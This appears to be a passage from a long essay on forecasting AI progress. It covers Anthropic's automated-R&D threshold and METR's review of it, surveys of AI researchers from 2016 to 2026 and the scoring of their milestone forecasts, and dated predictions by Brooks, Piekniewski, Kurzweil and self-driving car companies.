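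Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this overlooks that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Threefold progress then takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute does not change, but only three times the labour if experiment compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's remark about training compute does not settle this, because a company can run more experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster.

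The disagreement matters for premise 4 because research could keep accelerating on existing chips if AI labour produced most of the speedup. If experiments produced most of it, further acceleration would depend on building more chip factories and power stations, which AI has not yet made much faster.

Nobody has measured well how far labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using ten years of data from four laboratories. In one version of their analysis, researchers could replace computing power quite easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they could hardly replace it at all, so a shortage of computing power would soon hold up any amount of extra AI labour. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration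 over the next year, though that is a short period.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects a year of progress that would have taken two years without much help from AI, if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the gain, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

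*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the two earlier versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. The company does not say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

METR and Anthropic also had trouble agreeing about the recent past. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed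 the threshold, but Cotra, who read the public report in November, thought they had.

This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted about warnings. Anthropic wrote down in advance what would count as an alarm, had the best data on the question, and still could not tell whether the alarm had gone off. The gradual progress fits Christiano's picture better. AI that was mediocre at AI research came first, and it sped up progress for months before anyone could say it was good.

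### The premises still untested

Anthropic uses each Claude model to help build the next, which supports premise 2. Premise 1 is only partly true so far. METR reported that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

The evidence on premise 3 is a single change of pace. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount of experiment compute stays fixed, and doubling the AI's ability is equivalent to doubling the labour. By Greenblatt's formula, each doubling of ability then multiplies research output by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress speeds up if each doubling makes the next less than 46%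 harder, and slows down if it makes the next more than 46% harder. One doubling of the pace at one company, over a year in which people still did part of the work and the supply of computing power kept growing, is not enough to show which case holds.

The evidence supports Premise 5 only in narrow fields. AlphaZero far surpassed the best Go players, and Mythos Preview far surpassed a skilled person at speeding up a small program, so human level is not a natural limit in work where a machine can score every attempt. Nobody has built a machine that matches the best people at choosing what to study or governing a company, so nobody has been able to see whether the next version would surpass them.

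## Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody in 2018 had data like METR's, but people could at least ask AI researchers when machines would match humans and how soon afterwards they would surpass them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the most quoted survey, which Grace of AI Impacts led and 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016.

### Human level and beyond, as of 2016

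Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 21% replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, so people with strong views had no special reason to answer. The team also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied. They had more citations on average than the respondents, but citation counts were only weakly related to respondents' forecasts.

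The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of numbers, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three points, where Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI within t years. They then averaged the curves of all n people:

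F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The average reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

An average of 10% doesn't show how many researchers gave HLMI at least a 10% chance. The average would be 10% if everybody gave HLMI that chance, but also if a tenth of the researchers were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. It therefore doesn't support the 2017 claim by the blog Slate Star Codex that half of experts gave above-human AI at least a 10% chance within ten years. The blog's main conclusion, that nobody could claim all serious researchers considered HLMI far off, was better supported. Several respondents were almost certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

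Both sides of the House hearing could have cited this survey. Persons had said general AI was unlikely for decades, and the date by which the average researcher gave even odds was more than four decades away. Brockman had said that nobody could confidently rule it out in the near term, and the survey's 10% chance by 2025 is too high to ignore. The survey could hardly have supported Persons's "if at all", because the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted always reach 100% eventually.

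The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI, and the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25%. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50%. Half of those who judged the intelligence-explosion argument itself thought it unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. Most researchers therefore did not expect a sudden jump, though many thought superintelligence would follow HLMI within a generation.

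*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes an earlier poll that asked about superintelligence directly. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, sent it to 193 fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". All 80 were right that it would not arrive by March 2026. But "more than 25 years" has no upper limit, so the poll gives little indication of when most of them expected it.

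### Two wordings, 77 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents when every occupation, rather than every task, would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast gave a 10% chance of this within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

The two dates are inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the survey's forecast for it was 77 years later. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

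The order of the questions may explain part of the difference between the two dates. Before giving a date, people who got the version about jobs had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. If so, the later date may be the more carefully considered one, but neither can be called the researchers' settled opinion.

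The survey also compared two ways of asking for the same forecast. Half the respondents named the years for given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In the team's regression, the people who named years gave dates about 30% closer. The effect was larger in a 2023 repeat of the survey, where a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 when they gave probabilities.

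Answers also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with first degrees from Asian universities gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North American universities. The gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years) was similar. Seniority made no clear difference.

Each respondent received a randomly chosen wording, so a gap between wordings can only come from the question, and it shows that people were forming their answers on the spot. The regional gap may reflect real differences of opinion. Its recurrence in later surveys suggests that it does, although nobody has shown what causes it. Grace and colleagues inferred respondents' origins from where they took their first degree, and many of the graduates of Asian universities were working in the West.

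The answers about the respondents' own profession are even odder. Asian graduates expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but to replace AI researchers only after 109. They also expected every job to be automatable after 104 years, five years earlier than their date for AI research, which is itself a job. Only 97 people in all answered the question about every job, so the groups behind these figures were small. Even so, few respondents can have checked whether their own answers were consistent, since only 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

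### Walsh's survey and the three conferences of 2018

In early 2017, Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He wanted to check the best-known earlier survey, which Bostrom had helped run in 2012 and 2013. Its median date was 2040, but 72 of its 170 respondents were attending a conference on AGI, and people who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than most.

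Walsh's results supported his suspicion. The AI experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, and the robotics experts by 2065. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker program. Their median answer was 2039, almost the same as in the earlier survey. He concluded that the public expected too much too soon.

Walsh's date of 2061 was close to Grace's, though Walsh had asked about something much easier, machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues presented his figures as confirming their result. But if researchers had been thinking carefully about the definition, Walsh's date should have been clearly earlier. They may have associated "human-level AI" with a date around 2060, with the exact definition making little difference to their answers.

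Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried to avoid this by leaving out terms such as AGI. In July and August 2018, weeks after the House hearing, they approached people in person at ICML, the general AI conference IJCAI and a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 addresses and got 164 complete responses, about 40%. They asked about the share of paid human tasks that AI could perform at least as well as a typical person.

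The median answers were that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. The median forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. When the question required one broadly capable system instead of many specialised ones, the median for 90% rose to 32.5 years and the median for 99% stayed at 50 years. Fifteen people gave at least one answer that amounted to "never", such as a date more than 5,000 years away.

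Respondents' estimates of what AI could do in 2018 ranged from almost nothing to almost everything, and these answers deserve more attention than they got. People who disagree that much about existing systems are bound to disagree about future ones. The respondents probably also had different ideas of what a task is.

Forecasts varied more by conference than by job or region. People at the Prague meeting, who had chosen human-level AI as their subject, expected 90% or 99% automation in roughly half the time others did, and were more certain of their dates. They might have known more about the subject, or they might have chosen it because they already believed human-level AI was near. A survey cannot separate these two explanations.

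Gruetzemacher and colleagues also showed people OpenAI's graph of training compute, which was doubling every 3.5 months, and asked how likely the trend was to continue. Their combined forecast was a more than 75% chance that it would last another ten years. By then training compute would have grown about 20 billion-fold, which by Carey's estimates even the American government could not have paid for. This is the clearest error in any of the surveys, and respondents could have avoided it at the time with a few minutes of arithmetic.

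Four calibration questions were meant to show who was good at forecasting. They asked for the probability of events within about three years:

- self-driving cars that need no driver within a set area (level 4) by the end of 2019
- cars that need no driver anywhere (level 5) by the end of 2021
- a milestone by DeepMind
- for people in Stockholm, a win by OpenAI over a professional Dota 2 team, and for people in Prague, the use of faked videos to influence the American elections

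Gruetzemacher and colleagues published before the answers could be scored. They noticed that 41 of the 157 experts had answered at least one question with 0% or 100%, a certainty that hardly anyone could justify. Accounting for this overconfidence barely improved their statistical model of the long-range forecasts, and they called the result inconclusive. One question was whether a car would be able to drive itself everywhere by the end of 2021. None could, so any expert who answered 100% was wrong.

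### Repeat surveys, 2019 to 2023

In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, several of whom were also on Grace's team, surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 replied, and 296 of those gave usable forecasts. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2060. Reanalysing the 2016 answers by the same method gave 2058, but for a harder target that covered every task.

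Zhang and colleagues also surveyed people from the 2016 survey again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In the three years between the surveys, AlphaZero, BERT and GPT-2 had appeared and OpenAI Five had beaten the Dota champions. The group's predicted date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the progress of those years had made them expect HLMI sooner.

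In the larger sample, researchers' forecasts for particular tasks did change. The forecast date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved about 25 years earlier, to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Yet people who gave early dates for such tasks did not give earlier dates for human-level AI. Most researchers seem not to have based their forecasts for human-level AI on their forecasts for particular tasks.

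The effects of wording and region appeared again. Zhang and colleagues report that people who named years for given probabilities gave dates 57% closer than the rest, and that Asian graduates gave dates 49% closer than North American ones. Both percentages are misread coefficients from a logarithmic scale, and the correct figures are about 43% and 39%. The team also warns that none of these results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors it tested.

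AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The later round reached authors from six publication venues and offered them $50 each. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results of both in 2025. The whole series looks like this:

| Survey | Replies | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | every task | 2061 |
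| | | every job | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 experts | most professions, at typical human level | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 (40%) | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| | | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 (17%) | every task | 2060 |
| | | every job | 2164 |
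| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | every task | 2047 |
| | | every job | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in the six years to 2022, a period that included GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. It then fell by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) came out. The change of sample does not explain the drop, because researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same dates in 2023 as the others. Specialists had known the kind of model behind ChatGPT for two years, so the drop suggests that many researchers in other parts of the field had paid little attention to language models until they used one.

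The old inconsistencies remained in 2023. The predicted date for machines doing every job was 69 years later than the date for every task (HLMI). The HLMI date had moved 14 years closer since 2016, but the dates for 15 of the 18 particular tasks that Grace and colleagues compared had moved further away. They also estimated the time to HLMI indirectly by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. Someone who had seen 20% of the distance covered in five years would need another 20 years at the same rate. The median of these projections was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked about HLMI directly, and far from the 93 years they gave for every job.

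Researchers' opinions about what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed very little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reported that the median chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions was still 10% within two years of HLMI, and was 60% within thirty years.

The low response rate is less of a problem than it looks, though it may have biased the sample against people in industry, who were the most likely to have seen unreleased models. Their share was only 61% as large among those who replied in 2023 as among those who did not. Grace and colleagues do not consider researchers reliable forecasters, citing the framing effects and the wide disagreement. They argue only that researchers are among the best placed to make an educated guess.

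### Panels since 2023

More recent surveys have mostly used standing panels of specialists and experienced forecasters, so their results are not directly comparable with those from surveys of conference authors. One panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth round, from April and May 2026. It reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

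In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey round closed, several years earlier than the median expert expected. That is a large error for a near-term forecast, although the problems change from quarter to quarter and a later set could be harder.

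People who entered an open forecasting survey about 2025 did better on such questions. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. They chose to take a survey about AI progress, so they were probably more bullish than most researchers.

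These forecasters did well on short-range questions, but a good record over one year gives little help in choosing between their date of 2030 and later ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

### The milestones of 2016 against the record

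Grace and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty and asked in 2016 about 32 narrower tasks. Respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, even if none decided to. The question was sensible, but the forecasts are hard to score because a task that nobody has attempted may still be feasible.

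Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, made the first full attempt. By early 2023 the researchers should have expected nine of the tasks to be done, and Levermore judged that ten were. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the researchers gave to a task by that date and o is 1 if it had happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, they would have scored 0.26, and if the dates had been closer by the same factor, 0.29.

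Levermore calls this a fairly good job, and the researchers did predict the overall pace fairly well. But with ten of 32 tasks done, giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Choosing 31% would have required hindsight, so the comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, but it suggests that they knew roughly how many tasks AI would master and had little idea which ones.

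The count also depends on who is judging. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the milestones had been achieved by January 2022, whereas the 2016 answers implied about four. They looked for a public result on the task as described. They noted that language models could perhaps already write the essays and answer the questions, but nobody had tested them on exactly those tasks. Levermore was willing to judge feasibility from what similar systems could do, and he admits that some of his verdicts were subjective.

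The table below gives the year by which the average researcher in 2016 thought each task had a 50% chance of being achieved. A task counts as met if a public system has done it, or something clearly as hard, at the level described. It counts as late if its date passed without such a result.

| Task | Expected | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: still unmet in January 2022 |
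| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 by Pluribus, with a dispute over the format |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Late: robots could fold clothes by 2025, but slowly |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Late: AlphaStar beat all but the top 0.15% in 2019 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met by 2023 for widely used languages |
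| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Met by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as staff | 2024 | Disputed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Met in 2020 by Agent57 |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Met for short passages, disputed for long ones |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Met in 2023 by GPT-4, with some dispute |
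| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Disputed |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not yet due: driverless trucks work on a few routes |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2028 | Partly met |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Untested |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems, and choose them too | 2059 | Proofs met, choice of theorems disputed |

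Several verdicts depend on details of the task descriptions. Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker, but every hand started with the same number of chips, whereas in the World Series a player's losses carry over. Zhang and colleagues count the task as met, which is reasonable because the hard part of poker is the same. On the essay task, a reader of Levermore's article had a GPT-3.5 essay that earned a 5 or perhaps a 6, not quite a high mark, and Levermore thought GPT-4 was good enough. The essay must also pass plagiarism detectors. A newly written text does so, though it might not pass newer software that detects AI writing, which the researchers of 2016 had no reason to consider.

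The telephone banking milestone is hard to judge because the system must not annoy customers more than human staff do, and banks have different ideas of what is annoying. An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard download chart in November 2025, but that takes only a few thousand sales, far fewer than a song needs to reach the Top 40. GPT-6 Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people need, which may meet the novice-level milestone for simple puzzles but not for fast action games.

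Researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task. According to Zhang and colleagues, university groups with little computing power had won most of the yearly contests, and no large laboratory had made a serious attempt. The task may have been feasible for years, but the contest organisers disagreed. They suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to a game in which the player sees only the screen.

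The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define each curve. For the Atari task, the first method gives 2025 and the second gives late 2033 from the same answers. By either method, the researchers were too cautious. Even those surveyed in 2019, about half a year before DeepMind announced Agent57, gave the task a 50% chance of being achieved by 2024.

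Of the eleven tasks in the table that were due by the end of 2026, six were done by their dates on a fair reading and four were late. This is roughly what one should expect, because researchers gave each task an even chance of being done by its date. But the errors were large in both directions. Manual tasks came late, while tasks involving words or symbols came early, sometimes by decades. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a program could match the best Putnam contestants. In November 2025, when shop staff could still fold laundry faster than any robot, DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, on which the best student had scored 90.

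The respondents could hardly have foreseen in 2016 that predicting text would lead to machines that could do mathematics. They had more reason to be cautious in their forecast for laundry, because Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that seeing and moving, which people find easy, are among the hardest things to build into a machine. They seem to have ranked many tasks by how difficult they are for people, as critics of AI also tended to do.

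This pattern affects HLMI and superintelligence differently. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so it can't arrive before the last task is automated. Robots that can fold and assemble have been late to arrive, which is a reason not to forecast HLMI much earlier because of progress in mathematics. An intelligence explosion requires only the automation of AI research, which is mostly done on computers. Respondents in 2016 expected their own job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, and expected AI to perform surgery and write bestselling novels sooner. Slate Star Codex suggested that they knew from daily experience how hard their job was, and pictured other people's work more vaguely. They were right that it is hard, and AI cannot yet do it alone. But ten years after the survey, Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code.

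## Dated predictions by individuals

The surveys reported averages of anonymous answers, so nobody can ask an individual researcher why a forecast was wrong. Some people have made dated forecasts under their own names. These are better evidence of judgement than general opinions because they can be proved wrong. Someone who said in 2018 that AI was overhyped could treat almost any later event as support, but a forecast that no major American city would have a certain kind of driverless taxi before 2032 could be wrong by a definite number of years.

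Dated forecasts can still make forecasters look more skilled than they are. If a thousand people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and those 31 will attract the press attention. Forecasters also choose which of their beliefs to publish. And whoever scores a forecast already knows the result when interpreting its wording, which is a particular problem when forecasters score their own predictions.

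### Brooks's list of 1 January 2018

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later disputed Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight on New Year's Day 2018. He promised to review it every January until 2050, when he would be 95, so that people could hold him accountable. In the list, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime (not before 2050).

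Brooks based his dates on how much of a technology people already made and used on a large scale. Electric cars were easy by this test because factories had been making most of the parts for a century. He thought a technology that existed only as a prototype was a long way off, and one that nobody had shown even in a laboratory was much further off. He also expected adoption to be slow. For example, engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996, but the old one still carried 99% of traffic in 2014. Brooks admitted that his own rules would have predicted a complete switch by about 2010.

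Some of his entries on cars, robots and AI are:

| Brooks's wording in 2018 | Date | His verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: language models |
| Driverless taxis "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with "arbitrary" stopping places | NET 2032 | Seems to have happened, but he discounts it |
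| A conversational agent that "carries long term context" | Deployed in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Deployed NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| An AI system "at the level of a mouse" | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

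Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he marked seven more entries before their dates arrived and counted 19 still open.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens. Of the 18 entries in the table on cars, only one also has a latest date. Someone who believed that no new technology ever works would have scored almost as well on that table as Brooks. His entries still have some weight because company leaders were promising many of the same things within two or three years, so he risked looking foolish.

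Brooks's entry on the "next big thing" matters most here because it bears on whether the methods of 2018 would be enough, and his verdict on it is hard to accept. He points out that language models became the accepted big thing in 2023, the first year he had allowed, and that the key paper, on the transformer, had already been published in 2017, when he made his prediction that it would exist. He concedes that he had no idea it would be language models. He was right that something big would arrive, but he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning. In the same scorecard he describes them as built on the old kind of neural network with many more layers.

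Brooks may have been too hard on himself about the conversational agent. He objects that language models retain nothing beyond the text in front of them. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. This arguably meets the wording of his prediction, though it falls short of the system he wants, one that keeps learning from experience.

The scorecard also includes a rare admission that Brooks left a prediction out. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin trading at around $14,000, he nearly predicted when it would fall to $200, but decided against it because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was sensible, but it means readers can judge his list only on the predictions he felt sure enough to publish.

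### Piekniewski's AI winter

An AI winter is a period when interest and funding collapse, as they did in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. On 28 May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted another in a blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*, which drew nearly a quarter of a million views in five months.

Piekniewski took some of his evidence from the field's mood, noting that the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng had posted 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 and only 0.26 in 2018. This is very weak evidence, since Ng was busy starting companies. Piekniewski's technical argument, in the version VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), was much better. He looked at OpenAI's graph of training compute, then less than two weeks old, and drew the opposite conclusion to Brockman's. Image classifiers had stopped improving much at about a hundred times AlexNet's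 compute. The projects that used far more were game-playing programs, which needed it to generate their own practice data. He concluded that extra compute helps little without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that much.

Piekniewski overlooked text as a source of training data. Two weeks later OpenAI published GPT, which learned from ordinary books, and the internet held enough writing to train its successors for years. He had even suggested that machines should learn by predicting what they would perceive next. Language models do this with words, but he was thinking of video and robots.

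His forecast had no date. He compared it to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen but cannot be timed. When he reviewed the post in October, in *AI winter* (2018), he called hype "a lagging indicator", so he did not treat conference tickets selling out in minutes as evidence against his forecast. He counted the closure of Brooks's company Rethink Robotics as evidence for it. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, the video game Montezuma's Revenge remained unsolved, but three days later he added that OpenAI had beaten it.

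*The prospect of an AI winter* makes such a forecast testable by defining a winter as a fall of at least half in the world's yearly investment in AI. It gives that a 5% chance by 2030. Nothing close to that has happened. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described a cold snap at most, and spending has kept rising since. However, Piekniewski's prediction that problems would appear first in self-driving cars did hold for several years.

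### The guesses in "Architects of Intelligence"

In the same year the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 leading figures in AI, including Hinton, LeCun and Li, and asked each for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) reports that five refused and that most of the other 18 wanted to remain anonymous. The only two named guesses are the earliest, 2029, from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who worked at Google, and the latest, 2200, from Brooks. Axios's *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes Brooks calling Kurzweil's date "nonsense."

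The mean of the 18 guesses was 2099 and the median about 2093, some thirty years later than the average forecast in the large 2016 survey. Four people expected AGI by 2040. The respondents were among the best-informed people in the field, but their numbers do not look calculated. All but two of the 18 guesses are either a multiple of ten years ahead, such as 50 or 100, or a round calendar year, such as 2040 or 2200. Ford called the survey "very informal". Most of the guesses are anonymous, so nobody will be able to score them by person.

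Since 1999, Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2029. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he said that by then computers would match people wherever people were still superior, and quickly pass them. In 2018 this was the earliest date in Ford's book, but by 2026 many forecasters had moved close to it. Even if AGI arrives in 2029, that will be weak evidence for his method of extrapolating exponential growth in computing. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked the past predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil's. Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

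### Self-driving cars, promised and delivered

Self-driving cars are a good test of dated predictions because many people gave dates and anyone can see whether a car has a driver. The predictions had some basis. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich got a van to drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In late 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, began sending cars with nobody inside onto public roads near Phoenix.

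Elon Musk said in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. Brooks judged both predictions wrong, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives targets of 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford. Early in 2018, Musk also said that a Tesla would certainly drive itself across the United States by that summer. According to Piekniewski, the trip was no longer a priority by August. In October, Tesla removed the "full self-driving" option from its order page.

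Chris Urmson, who helped pioneer Google's self-driving cars and then founded a rival company, was more cautious. In a June 2019 interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, and driverless cars everywhere only in 30 to 50 years.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 | Missed |
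| General Motors: driverless cars in 2019 | Missed; it closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in 2024 |
| Ford: driverless cars in 2021 | Missed; its joint venture, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
| Musk, 2018: coast-to-coast drive by summer | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |
| Urmson, June 2019: hundreds or thousands of vehicles within five years | Met by Waymo |

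Brooks keeps a slide of twenty forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late. He uses the slide to illustrate hype, so it is not a fair sample of what everyone in the industry believed. But these executives had the most information, and they were all too optimistic. They also had an incentive to be optimistic, since they had to sell cars and reassure investors.

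The main obstacle was the number of unusual situations the cars had to handle. Waymo's cars near Phoenix had trouble in 2018 with left turns and with merging onto freeways, and one person familiar with the company said "the edge cases are endless". Cruise's cars sometimes could not detect whether an object was moving. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software spent seconds trying to classify what its sensors had picked up.

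A demonstration hides this problem. Piekniewski noted that Nvidia's test cars could not go ten miles in 2017 without a person taking over. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every half a million miles. Not every takeover prevents a crash, but a car that needs help once every thousand miles is far from ready to drive alone, even though it will look impressive in a demonstration. METR's best-known figures for language models, by comparison, are for tasks that a model completes half the time.

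Cruise encountered one of these rare cases in San Francisco in October 2023, when a conventional car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her along the street. The company was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors then suspended the service and gave up on it a year later.

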